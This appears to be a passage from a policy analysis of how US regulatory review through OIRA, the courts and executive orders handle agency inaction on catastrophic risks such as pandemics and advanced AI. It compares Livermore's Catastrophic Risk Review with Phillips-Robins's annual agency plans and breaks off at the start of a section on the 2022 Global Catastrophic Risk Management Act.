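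Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, argued that special interests seek deregulation, delay and weak rules as often as they seek too much regulation. They still supported review by OIRA, because an office that deals with every industry is harder for any one industry to capture. But they thought OIRA should also review inaction, starting with rulemaking petitions that agencies had denied or ignored. They point out in a shorter account, *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* in The Regulatory Review, that reviewing only what agencies do may reduce overregulation but will make underregulation worse.

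The rules that agencies should have issued but did not are hard to count because most leave no record. Livermore and Revesz show that it is not safe to assume that agencies regulate too much, but they do not show that agencies regulate too little overall. Livermore accepts that an agency may regulate too much in a field that the White House has made a priority. His argument requires only that catastrophic risk is not such a field.

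Some complaints about overregulation are compatible with his view. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2006) objected that agencies have an incentive to slant cost-benefit analyses in favor of the rules they want, and proposed a contest among outside analysts. An agency could easily exaggerate the benefits of the rules it proposes while neglecting better ones. Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Capture and Agency Inaction* quotes the complaint that rules accumulate like pebbles until they block a river. According to that complaint, OIRA has about 50 full-time staff to review old rules, and the agencies spend about 7,000 times as much as it does. OIRA would face the same shortage of staff and money if it were asked to look for missing rules.

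Steinzor (2012) proposes abolishing OIRA's review of individual rules and leaving presidents to control agencies through their appointees. Delays at OIRA give her some support. At one point while Sylvia Burwell was Obama's budget director, OIRA had held 14 of the 20 EPA rules under review for more than 90 days, including 13 for more than a year, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Abolishing review would remove an obstacle to action, but it would not give any agency a reason to take up a neglected risk.

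### What courts will and will not compel

A company can usually sue over a new rule it dislikes. Suing to make an agency issue a rule is much harder, even though the Administrative Procedure Act seems to treat the two alike. The Act defines "agency action" to include a failure to act, and it lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Livermore calls this provision "nearly a dead letter" because plaintiffs have to prove so much.

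The Supreme Court narrowed courts' power to compel agencies to act in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmentalists wanted the Interior Department to ban off-road vehicles from wilderness areas that Congress had told it to protect. The Court refused to order a ban because Congress had left the means of protection to the department, and judges can compel only a specific step that the law requires. Shapiro explains in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law* (2019) that unless Congress has ordered a particular rule, people who want one must petition the agency and then sue if it refuses or fails to respond.

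People who sue an agency for refusing to act seldom win. Judges usually accept the agency's explanation that it has other priorities, lacks the necessary scientific information, or does not consider the problem serious. An agency that declined to guard against an unprecedented pandemic could truthfully give either of the first two reasons. The challenger also has little evidence to draw on, because the record consists mainly of the petition and the agency's letter refusing it.

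Judges are much tougher on repeals than on failures to act, because an agency that repeals a safety rule has to overcome the evidence it collected when it wrote the rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts.

#### When a petition succeeds

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known exception. The EPA had denied a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covered those gases and that the agency had given no statutory reason for refusing to decide whether they were dangerous. The EPA issued its first limits in 2010, more than ten years after the petition.

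To sue, plaintiffs need standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and actual or imminent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Massachusetts could sue because it was losing coastline to rising seas. A small yearly chance that an engineered pathogen will kill almost everyone fits these requirements poorly, because the harm would threaten everyone alike and may never happen. Staszewski's *The Federal Inaction Commission* adds that the Supreme Court has barred suits over such shared grievances even where Congress expressly allowed them.

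#### Delay

An agency can also avoid a lawsuit over a refusal by never answering. PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental matters, obtained EPA documents about 50 unanswered petitions. The agency had no record of formal action on 34 of them and could not find copies. HuffPost's *Scrutinizing Inaction* describes a petition to regulate coal ash that had been before the EPA since early 2004. The government began to work seriously on the problem only after a huge pond of ash burst at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, in December 2008.

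Where Congress has set no deadline, courts mostly defer to the agency's own timetable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*. In an opinion by Judge Pillard (2023), a federal appeals court ruled against investors who had waited several years for decisions on their visa petitions. Sylvester (2024) found that some courts automatically order an agency to act once it misses a statutory deadline, while others treat the missed deadline as only one factor among several. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, expected the second Trump administration's staff cuts to make delays much longer.

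#### Why judges hold back

In *Judicial Review of Agency Inaction*, Bressman (2004) traces the Supreme Court's reluctance to review agency inaction to the popular view that politically accountable officials should be the main check on agencies. Shapiro considers this a poor safeguard for the people regulations protect, and thinks judges should demand fuller explanations.

Courts also have a practical reason for caution. A judge who ordered the government to start work on a pathogen rule would be taking staff away from other work without knowing how valuable that work was. Better explanations would not solve this, because a judge sees one dispute at a time, and comparing neglected risks requires looking at all of them.

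### The cost of acting after *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*

The 1946 Act's procedures were brief, but courts and later reformers turned them into heavy burdens on rulemaking, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a research group. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have increased the risk that a rule will fail after years of work.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use an old section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. This is a serious obstacle to regulating catastrophic risks, since few statutes mention advanced AI or engineered pathogens. The doctrine matters most for expensive measures. A requirement to screen orders for synthetic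 DNA might cost too little to count as a major question, while strict controls on a whole industry probably would count.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) reports that courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months.

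Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 cases from the first 14 months.

| How the court reached its decision | Cases | Courts accepted the agency's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
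| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

One large study had put the agencies' success rate under *Chevron* at 77.4%. If the two figures were comparable, the expected value of a rule that depended on a disputed reading would have fallen by about a quarter, while an agency that did nothing would face no more legal risk than before. The comparison is rough, because the cases differ and agencies may now avoid legal arguments they expect to lose. The high success rate where statutes grant discretion suggests that Congress could protect a future rule on catastrophic risk by saying plainly that the agency may decide what safety requires.

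Bolinder (2026) argues that under *Loper Bright* and *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 decision on environmental reviews, courts review an agency's legal authority strictly but its reasoning leniently. An agency with clear authority might therefore have considerable freedom in how it analyzes an uncertain catastrophe.

*Loper Bright* could make some rules last longer. Under *Chevron*, as Shapiro observed, a new administration could sometimes repeal a rule by adopting a different plausible reading of the same statute. If a court has now held that the best reading authorizes the rule, later officials cannot claim that they lack the power to keep it and would have to defend the repeal on other grounds.

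So far, though, the decision has helped deregulation more. Before proposing a rule, agencies increasingly consider whether their reading of the law will survive independent judicial review, according to *Ryan Mulvey on Loper's Impact on Rulemaking* (2026) from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the change. The Trump administration says it completed 646 deregulatory actions in 2025. Opponents also have longer to challenge old rules, because the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the usual six-year limit for suing begins when a rule injures the plaintiff. A new company can therefore challenge a rule issued long before the company existed.

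### Why catastrophic risks attract so little attention

Every possible regulation faces these obstacles, yet agencies still issue thousands of rules. Livermore gives three reasons why regulations on catastrophic risk have more trouble than most: nobody is clearly responsible for these risks, most of the people at risk cannot vote in American elections, and people reason poorly about rare events.

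#### Split or missing authority

Livermore's main example of split authority is Covid-19. Cities, states and the federal government each controlled part of the response, and different federal agencies handled outbreak monitoring, vaccines and medical supplies. Public health experts had long warned of a severe pandemic, and earlier outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous. Livermore thinks the response was probably worse because no single competent agency had a clear duty to prepare.

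The pandemic supports Livermore's view that method was not the main barrier. Governments prepared badly even though earlier pandemics had given analysts a rough frequency, the harm would come soon enough that discounting mattered little, and most of the useful measures were familiar. However, the health department had held a broad legal mandate for emergency preparedness since 2006, so it had more authority to act than he suggests.

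In September 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 outbreak, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that an influenza pandemic could cost the United States as much as $3.8 trillion. Trump ordered a task force on better influenza vaccines that month. The estimate covered a closely related danger, but it was not enough to prepare the country, because an analysis has to reach someone with the money and authority to use it.

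Climate change also involves many agencies, including the EPA, the Departments of Energy and Agriculture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA. Livermore thinks the situation is worse for advanced AI and bioengineering, because in 2022 no agency had taken a leading role comparable to the EPA's on climate. Agencies that share a risk may each expect another to act. If a risk is in no agency's mandate, an official who wants to work on it may first have to show that it is part of the job.

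#### Voters and everyone else

Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a catastrophe would harm every country equally, about 96% of the victims would have no vote in the United States. Livermore thinks self-interested voters and politicians will therefore do less about it than would be best for the world as a whole. He points to the first years of Covid-19, when rich countries had more vaccine than they needed while poorer ones went short, which gave the virus more chances to mutate.

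Time creates a similar mismatch. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a devastating asteroid strike. The chance of at least one strike over 50,000 years, roughly the time since modern human thought emerged, is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A president who ignored the danger for a four-year term would have about a 1 in 250,000 chance of presiding over the disaster. If every president for thousands of years made the same choice, almost all would seem to have been right, but together they would have accepted a risk of about 5%.

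The long-run figure is more useful for understanding the political problem than for deciding whether to act. A one-in-a-million chance of losing every American in a single year has an expected cost of $4.7 billion, so a government that could remove that risk for $1 billion a year should do so even if it ignored everything after the next budget. A cumulative figure matters more for a measure such as a permanent catalog of asteroid orbits, which protects people for many years after the government has paid for it.

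Governments neglect foreigners and later generations because those people cannot vote in American elections. But this also leaves something unexplained, which is why voters do not insist on protecting themselves. Shulman and Thornley find that the benefits to Americans alone, mostly those already alive, would justify the cost of measures against catastrophe. If so, selfish voters who understood the risks would demand more protection than they get.

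#### The psychology of rare events

Livermore's third reason may fill that gap. People sometimes treat a small enough probability as zero. They may also avoid thinking about nuclear war or extinction because it frightens them and they feel helpless. Some play down the danger because they dislike the available remedies. For example, a person who distrusts government supervision of technology may prefer to believe that AI doesn't need it.

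Some of these tendencies make people worry too much about a risk rather than neglect it. Parson objected to Posner that people tend to overestimate risks they dread, and Livermore adds that films can make a catastrophe vivid. Such fears can draw public money to a dramatic threat while a duller one, such as poor ventilation in hospitals, goes unnoticed. An agency that followed public concern would therefore have a distorted agenda, though it would not always do too little. Psychology gives stronger support for comparing risks systematically than for the claim that people always worry too little.

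### When the government's own actions create the risk

Livermore accepts that an agency could create or worsen a catastrophic risk by acting, but he considers inaction a far more likely cause. That is plausible for safety regulators but less so for the government as a whole. His essay opens with the first test of an atomic bomb, which was a federal project.

Research on dangerous pathogens is a harder case for him, because it continues today and the government pays for much of it. In 2011 news emerged that two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Supporters thought such work would help scientists recognize dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared a modified virus could escape.

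In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health then paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon reported in 2016 that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would happen. It therefore concentrated on how much a modification would add to the danger of a natural strain, and described the benefits qualitatively. The government ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous research in May 2025.

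This history is evidence against the third premise, because officials created the danger by approving grants. But regulatory review would not have covered those approvals, because a grant is not a regulation. The case better supports a broader version of Livermore's argument, that nobody is required to weigh the most consequential decisions about catastrophic risk, whether they are decisions to act or not.

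It also shows that a procedure can get an analysis ordered without solving the methodological problem. Gryphon had a clear assignment, a budget and official attention, but it still could not produce the probability that a full cost-benefit analysis would need.

Repealing a rule is another action that can increase risk. Bagley and Revesz found that OIRA had scrutinized deregulation less closely than regulation. In 2002, for example, the EPA made it easier for old power plants and factories to upgrade without installing modern pollution controls, and OIRA accepted the agency's view that the change was not economically significant. Under an administration that measures success partly by the number of repeals, removing existing safety rules may matter as much as failing to write new ones.

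### Whether procedure and method can be separated

Better methods of analysis might make agencies more likely to act on catastrophic risks, because agencies consider the coming review when they decide which rules to work on. Bagley and Revesz argue that officials know what OIRA is likely to reject, so they tend to choose projects whose benefits are easy to defend. The Transportation Department, for example, refused to propose some kinds of provision that it expected OIRA to oppose. The benefits of a rule to prevent a catastrophe would be uncertain, disputed and hard to quantify, which makes it an unattractive project from the start.

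If OIRA clearly accepted break-even analysis or carefully argued estimates of low probabilities, some officials might become more willing to start rulemakings on catastrophic risks. Better methods would then change agencies' agendas without any new procedure. The effect would probably be small for risks that no agency has authority to regulate.

Poor methods could also defeat a new procedure. Suppose the White House ordered a search for worthwhile measures and the analysts relied on the 7% discount rate. Some measures against distant harms would then fail a cost-benefit test that they would easily pass at 3%, and officials could later cite the result as a reason to ignore the risk.

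How much this objection matters depends on how many worthwhile measures would pass under current methods. Suppose there are 100 worthwhile measures, agencies now examine 10 of them, and 60% of those examined would pass under current methods. The table shows how many measures the government would adopt.

| | Agencies examine 10 | Agencies examine all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods approve 60% | 6 | 60 |
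| Better methods approve all | 10 | 100 |

On these invented numbers, Livermore is right to put a new procedure ahead of better methods, because the procedure alone adds 54 measures and better methods alone add only 4. But if agencies already examined 50 measures and current methods approved 10% of them, a new procedure would add 5 and better methods would add 45.

Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest, as Livermore believes, that current methods would approve a good share of measures against near-term dangers such as pandemics. For these measures, the government mainly needs someone to start the analysis. The approval rate would be much lower for refuges that protect distant generations, and nobody can say what it would be for measures against dangers whose probability is unknown.

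Even in the table, which favors Livermore, the two reforms together add 94 measures, while their separate gains sum to 58. Agencies would not examine the other 36 without a new procedure, and if they did, they would reject them under current methods.

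## Proposals for a White House review of catastrophic risks

In September 2022, Livermore and Phillips-Robins each drafted text for a president to sign, directing agencies to look for catastrophic risks before anyone proposes a rule. Phillips-Robins wrote his for an executive order carrying out Biden's 2021 memorandum on regulatory review. Livermore's would fit into any general order on the subject. Livermore wanted OIRA to run one search across the whole government, while Phillips-Robins wanted every agency with a relevant risk to report on it each year.

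### The Catastrophic Risk Review

Livermore's draft order defines catastrophic risks as those that "threaten the continued viability of the national community". It lists pandemics, environmental crises, asteroids, weapons of mass destruction and advanced technologies such as artificial intelligence and bioengineering. The order is broader than his essay, which refers to threats to civilization or humankind, because it would also cover a disaster that ruined only the United States.

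The Catastrophic Risk Review would then have four steps:

1. OIRA convenes a working group.
2. Each agency sends the group a preliminary plan to identify and examine the catastrophic risks within its mandate.
3. The public comments.
4. The group recommends regulatory or legislative reforms no later than 300 days after the president signs the order.

Livermore would have OIRA oversee the work and supply some of the staff. Officials from other agencies would join a coordinating group to contribute expertise and win their agencies' support. He wants the president to start the process personally so that agencies take it seriously.

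Livermore took the wording from Executive Order 13563, in which Obama gave agencies 120 days to send OIRA plans for reviewing their existing rules. The draft sets only the final deadline. If agencies again took 120 days, and the public had 60 days to comment, the working group would have four months to analyze every catastrophic risk facing the country. Livermore also kept Obama's proviso that each agency act "consistent with law and its resources and regulatory priorities". An agency with little money or interest could cite that phrase to justify a minimal plan.

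A more serious gap is that the draft order asks agencies only about risks within their mandates, while Livermore argues that no agency is clearly responsible for dangers such as advanced AI. The working group would have to identify those risks itself. The draft also never mentions costs or benefits, although Livermore's essay makes them the basis of the review. A president who wanted the review he describes would have to add an instruction to weigh costs and benefits, or put his text in an order that already contained one.

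### Why net benefits instead of precaution

Livermore wants the review to concentrate on measures with a high net present value. Suppose agencies suggest three measures, with invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of protective equipment | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Better ventilation in laboratories | $0.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
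| Refuges for a few survivors | $20 billion | $4 billion | −$16 billion |

Under Livermore's test, the working group would recommend the stockpile and the ventilation. A group that followed the precautionary principle might start with the refuges, because they are the only measure designed for the worst outcome.

Phillips-Robins rejects precaution mainly because he thinks it cannot guide a choice between dangerous options. Livermore is more concerned about OIRA's standing. OIRA's staff are used to asking whether benefits exceed costs. When Trump's first-term orders had them count repealed rules and net costs instead, critics called the orders irrational and inconsistent with OIRA's mission. Livermore thinks a precautionary review might draw the same criticism and would conflict with principles embedded in American administration.

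Livermore may well be right about the politics, but a net-benefit test favors measures against dangers that analysts already understand. An agency could use past pandemics to estimate the value of a stockpile, but it would struggle to estimate the value of research on AI safety, and the working group might pass over that research for this reason alone. Livermore partly allows for this by letting the review recommend changes to the methods of cost-benefit analysis. OIRA would learn which methods most need work from agencies' failed attempts to value particular measures.

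### What the review could recommend

Besides regulations, Livermore's review could recommend that Congress pass new laws or provide money, perhaps in OIRA's annual report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal rules. It could also identify research for the National Science Foundation to fund and questions for the National Academy of Sciences to study.

This breadth matters because many of the best-supported measures are not regulations. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package is spending, on things like prototype vaccines and a monitoring network, which OIRA's regulatory review does not cover. If the working group found that no agency had the authority to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, it could recommend a statute granting that authority.

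Livermore expects the first review to take the most effort, because the government has a backlog of unaddressed risks. After that, OIRA would collect information and coordinate agencies as part of its normal work. It would occasionally hold a larger review, with more staff and another round of public participation, to check progress on known risks and look for new ones, though he does not suggest how often. The draft order provides for only one round, so the routine would depend on OIRA's leaders choosing to continue it.

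### The prompt letters

Livermore argues that OIRA has started work at agencies before, mainly citing the prompt letter. John Graham, who led OIRA under George W. Bush, invented these letters to publicly ask agencies to take up a problem. OMB (2001) announced the first two on September 18, 2001, and said it had never before publicly used its analysts to encourage new regulation. The letters had no legal force. OIRA expected agencies to reply within 30 days, according to Ballotpedia's *OIRA prompt letter*.

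One of the first two letters urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats. The agency had estimated that after ten years the rule would prevent between 2,500 and 5,600 deaths a year. Over 20 years it expected benefits of $25 billion to $59 billion and costs of $400 million to $850 million. Even the lowest benefit estimate was 29 times the highest cost estimate. The FDA published the final rule in July 2003.

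Livermore calls this perhaps the most successful letter, and Graham credited it with starting a wider set of policies against trans fats. Harned and Gaudio, who worked for the legal foundation of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, assessed the letters after three years. They gave this one less credit in *OMB Prompt Letters*, pointing out that the FDA had proposed the rule in 1999, so Graham had only encouraged work already under way.

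Encouragement could still have been valuable. The FDA's estimated benefits, spread evenly over 20 years, come to between $100 million and $250 million a month, so a letter that brought the rule forward by one month would have been worth far more than the staff time it took. It is impossible to tell whether this letter sped up the rule.

The other letter asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to consider making workplace defibrillators a priority. In studies OMB cited, rescuers with a defibrillator revived 17% to 38% of people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital, compared with 2% to 5% without one. In 2003 OSHA published a technical bulletin that encouraged employers to install the devices but did not require it.

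In a third letter, dated December 7, 2001, OMB (2001) asked the Department of Transportation to give greater priority to a high-speed test of off-center frontal crashes. Graham wanted to reduce injuries to the legs and feet of people in cars and light trucks.

Some later letters seem to have made little difference. In 2003 OIRA asked two departments to mention trans fats and omega-3 fatty acids in their dietary guidelines. Harned and Gaudio found no sign that either replied before the new guidelines came out in 2005. In 2004 OIRA asked the EPA for rules on germs in beach water after the EPA had already indicated it would propose some.

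OIRA sent few of these letters. Livermore counts a dozen, as do Harned and Gaudio. The latter two note that OIRA reached 14 by including an agreement with the EPA on diesel engines and a letter to independent agencies suggesting 49 reforms. OIRA's website listed 15 in September 2019. Ballotpedia attributes all of them to Graham, who wrote the last no later than 2006. His successors added none in the next 13 years, which supports Livermore's criticism that the letters were ad hoc and that agencies could easily dismiss them as one official's personal views.

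The letters show that OIRA can ask an agency to act and sometimes get a response. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same for catastrophic risks, because food labels, defibrillators and crash tests each fell under one agency, and analysts could use ordinary medical or accident records to estimate their benefits.

### The regulatory lookback

Obama's regulatory lookback was larger and better organized. In January 2011 he told agencies to plan periodic reviews of their significant rules and decide whether to modify, streamline, expand or repeal them. OIRA, then led by Sunstein, set deadlines for preliminary plans, public feedback and final plans. According to Livermore, who relies on Sunstein's account, agencies identified several hundred initiatives and promised billions of dollars in net savings.

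This is the closest precedent for the Catastrophic Risk Review, because a president ordered it and agencies across the government had to respond. But the agencies' task was easier. They already had a list of their rules, staff who administered them, and companies eager to complain about the expensive ones. An agency looking for risks that no rule covers has no such list, and it is unlikely to hear from the people a future pandemic might kill, because they don't know they would be among the victims.

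Public comments alone have not produced much action. Harned and Gaudio describe an earlier effort in 2002, when 1,700 people and groups suggested rules to reform. OIRA turned these suggestions into 156 recommendations. A year and a half after the effort began, it announced that agencies would look into 34 of them, and by the time Harned and Gaudio wrote, no agency had acted on any. Early in Obama's presidency, OIRA collected many ideas for improving regulatory review itself, but Livermore regrets that no substantive reform followed. The lookback probably did better because agencies had to produce their own plans by fixed dates, which Livermore's draft order would also require.

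### The social cost of carbon

OIRA also led an interagency group under Obama that estimated the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. Agencies across the government used the figure in their analyses. The group's work supports Livermore's argument by showing that OIRA can get many agencies to agree on how to treat a global, long-term risk.

The group worked entirely inside the government, without public comment or peer review, and critics called it secretive. Livermore notes that anyone could still comment on each rule that used the estimate, but he thinks comments on the estimate itself would have made it more legitimate and might have given the group useful information. He contrasts the estimate with the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which went through both public comment and peer review and lasted much longer. His own proposal therefore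 includes at least one round of comments.

An open process has not always protected OMB's guidance from reversal. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 went through public comment and peer review, but Trump revoked it within 15 months. The social cost of carbon also changed with each president. The Obama and Biden administrations counted harm to the whole world, while the first Trump administration counted only harm to the United States.

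The carbon group also had a narrower job than Livermore's working group would have. It gave agencies a number to use in analyses they were already writing and left them to decide which rules to propose. Phillips-Robins adds that some of the climate models behind the number omit extreme outcomes. Agencies can therefore cooperate closely on a catastrophic risk and still leave its worst outcomes out of their analyses.

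### Annual plans from each agency

Phillips-Robins would require each agency with relevant risks to send OIRA a Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan every year. The plan would assess those risks and give expert estimates of their probability and size, with the uncertainty in each estimate. It would also propose ways to reduce the risks, such as regulations, new laws or action by other parts of the government.

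He would accompany the order with nonbinding principles encouraging each agency to keep a register of relevant risks and look for opportunities to reduce them. The principles would also extend the methods of Circular A-4 to decisions other than regulations, such as research grants. His model is a set of nonbinding principles on emerging technologies that OIRA and the White House science office issued under Obama.

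One proposed principle is that agencies should not dismiss a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. Phillips-Robins finds that some agencies do this, and observes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. A risk below such a threshold can still carry a large expected loss if it threatens every American life.

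The two proposals differ most in who would do the work.

| | Livermore's review | Phillips-Robins's annual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | A working group convened by OIRA | Each agency |
| Who must answer | Every agency | Agencies with relevant risks |
| Timing | Recommendations within 300 days, then periodic reviews | Every year |
| What the public sees | Material for comment, then recommendations | Agencies' reports |
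| What the president could enforce | The duty to send a preliminary plan | The duty to send an annual plan |
| What binds nobody | The recommendations | The principles |

Outsiders could do little to enforce either proposal, because executive orders on regulatory review usually state that they create no right to sue. A president could dismiss an agency head who refused to send a plan, but would be unlikely to do so over a poor one.

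Phillips-Robins relies on publicity instead. He expects public reports to attract attention from Congress and pressure from outside groups. If the health department reported a serious risk from engineered pathogens and proposed nothing, a senator could ask why at the next hearing. However, he thinks the annual plans that agencies already send OIRA have little effect. He would ask for more specific information, including probabilities, but he offers little reason why agencies would take the new reports more seriously than those plans.

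Livermore's working group would be better placed to compare risks. The health department has no reason to consider whether money for vaccines would do more good in NASA's asteroid search, and its annual plan would not cover that question. The group could also take up risks outside every agency's mandate, though agencies would not be asked about them under the draft order. Annual plans would do more to keep attention on a risk after the first year. A president could combine the two by ordering a single review and then using annual plans to check whether agencies had followed its recommendations.

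### Staff, money and diverted work

Livermore describes OIRA as "severely stretched" by its existing duties. He cites research by Alexander Bolton, Rachel Augustine Potter and Sharece Thrower, who documented falling staff numbers and their effect on OIRA's performance. With only about 50 full-time staff, OIRA would have to take people off regulatory review or hire new ones. A president could order the review alone, but Livermore doubts that it would be useful without more funding, so he wants the president to ask Congress for it. Annual plans would shift most of the writing to agencies, but OIRA staff would still have to read and compare them.

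Agencies' time is limited too. Harned and Gaudio assume that answering a prompt letter delays agency staff's work on other rules. Livermore agrees that this is true of both the letters and the lookback, and says it is hard to know whether either was a good use of agencies' resources.

A rough break-even calculation suggests that a review could justify a good deal of delay. If it delayed 20 rules by one month each, and each rule would bring net benefits of $1 billion a year, the delay would cost about $1.7 billion. Shulman and Thornley value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe at $646 billion. At that rate, the review would make up for the delay if it led to measures that lowered the risk by about 0.00026 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 390,000, ignoring the cost of the measures themselves. If agencies ignored the review's recommendations, the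 whole $1.7 billion would be wasted.

### A brake as an accelerator

OIRA has far more experience stopping rules than starting them, and this was true even under Graham. In his first six months he returned more than 20 draft rules to agencies for reconsideration, more than OIRA had returned in Clinton's eight years. He then took three years to send a dozen prompt letters. Harned and Gaudio approved of the returned rules but thought the letters were a poor use of resources. They wanted OIRA's staff to enforce existing requirements for analysis and revise burdensome old rules instead. Business groups that value OIRA as a gatekeeper might oppose giving it Livermore's task.

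Richard Murphy thinks the main attraction of Livermore's proposal is that it gives cost-benefit analysis a new role, prompting action. In his Jotwell review, "Armageddon, but with OIRA Instead of Bruce Willis", he notes that many progressives dislike formal cost-benefit analysis because they see it as a way to block useful regulations. Murphy shares some of their doubts. He finds some attempts to put money values on benefits very strained, and thinks the resulting numbers can look scientific while concealing value judgments.

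Murphy expects that a survey would find many agencies already reducing catastrophic risks. But given the pressures on them, he thinks they are probably neglecting other worthwhile measures. He admits that Covid-19 may be influencing his intuition.

His support depends on how OIRA would use cost-benefit analysis, which nobody can know in advance. The staff who review draft rules for excessive costs might judge new proposals just as skeptically. The interagency group could help, since it would include people whose job is to prevent pandemics or nuclear accidents. Publishing the analysis would also let outsiders see why the group had rejected a measure.

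### Each president's priorities

Livermore acknowledges that both of his main precedents served a president's political needs. The prompt letters helped the Bush administration avoid seeming too hostile to regulation, and the lookback helped Obama answer complaints that agencies regulated too much. A review of catastrophic risks could also serve political needs, and one administration might concentrate on climate change while the next left it out.

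OIRA's current leaders openly promote the president's program. Mark Paoletta, who was performing the duties of OIRA's administrator, introduced Trump's Regulatory Plan for 2026, writing that it embodied the principle that "our rights come from God, not government". Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that followed a recommendation to issue a new rule would also have to find ten old ones to repeal.

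White House officials can also use central control to relax safeguards. Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, describes the Trump administration's waivers and exemptions for individual companies as a new form of presidential control over agencies. He compares them to the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. To help the AI industry, the bill would let the White House science office exempt individual businesses from existing rules. Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, objects that officials could hand out such exemptions as political favors, with little oversight.

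A deregulatory president could still get some value from Livermore's review, which he expected to consider deregulation as well as regulation. Some existing rules may make catastrophes worse, for example by slowing vaccine approval in an emergency, and the working group could recommend changing them. The main danger is that an administration would look only for rules to repeal and then report that it had dealt with catastrophic risk.

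### The 2026 debate about OIRA's role

In October 2026 policy experts debated whether OIRA should review fewer rules. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, and the Tax Law Center at New York University scheduled the online panel for October 14. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* lists the speakers as Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center, Kristina Costa of the University of Chicago and the Cornell law professor K. Sabeel Rahman, with Aviva Aron-Dine of the Hamilton Project as moderator.

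Leiserson's *Reforming regulation*, which the organizers published for the event, proposes ending the requirement for cost-benefit analysis of rules on taxes and on benefit programs such as Social Security and Medicare. Formal cost-benefit analysis treats a payment from one person to another as a gain and a loss that cancel out, so it ignores the main purpose of these rules.

He gives the example of a tax avoidance strategy used by large business partnerships. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against it that were expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, the administration's analysis included only one economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs, and not the lost tax revenue.

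*Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts a follow-up essay from November in which Leiserson and his colleague Kathleen Bryant say they still want economic analysis of these rules, as long as it helps officials judge whether the results are worth the compliance and other costs.

Leiserson's proposal could make Livermore's more practical, although it does not concern catastrophic risk. Tax and transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review from 2002 to 2023. If OIRA no longer had to review their substance, it could move some of its economists to catastrophic risks without waiting for money from Congress. The change might reduce OIRA's workload by well under half, since some rules take much longer to review than others. Leiserson would also let OIRA coordinate other agencies' comments on these rules without having to approve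 the rules. OIRA would have a similar role in the Catastrophic Risk Review, bringing agencies together and making recommendations they could decline.

### Whether any president has adopted either plan

No administration has adopted the Catastrophic Risk Review or the annual risk plans. Biden had the best opportunity in April 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14094, the order on regulatory review that his 2021 memorandum had led people to expect. The order included neither proposal. Richard Revesz headed OIRA at the time, and he and Livermore had argued ten years earlier that the office should examine agencies' failures to act. Trump's orders on regulation have focused on repealing rules.

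Congress acted faster than either president. In December 2022, three months after Livermore and Phillips-Robins published their proposals, it passed a law requiring a federal assessment of catastrophic risks.

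## The 2022 law requiring a federal assessment of catastrophic risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of that year's defense authorization act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the greatest dangers to humanity and to plan how to keep Americans alive in a disaster. These duties apply whether or not any agency has proposed a regulation, so the Act partly meets Livermore's demand for a process that does not depend on one.

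### What the Act requires

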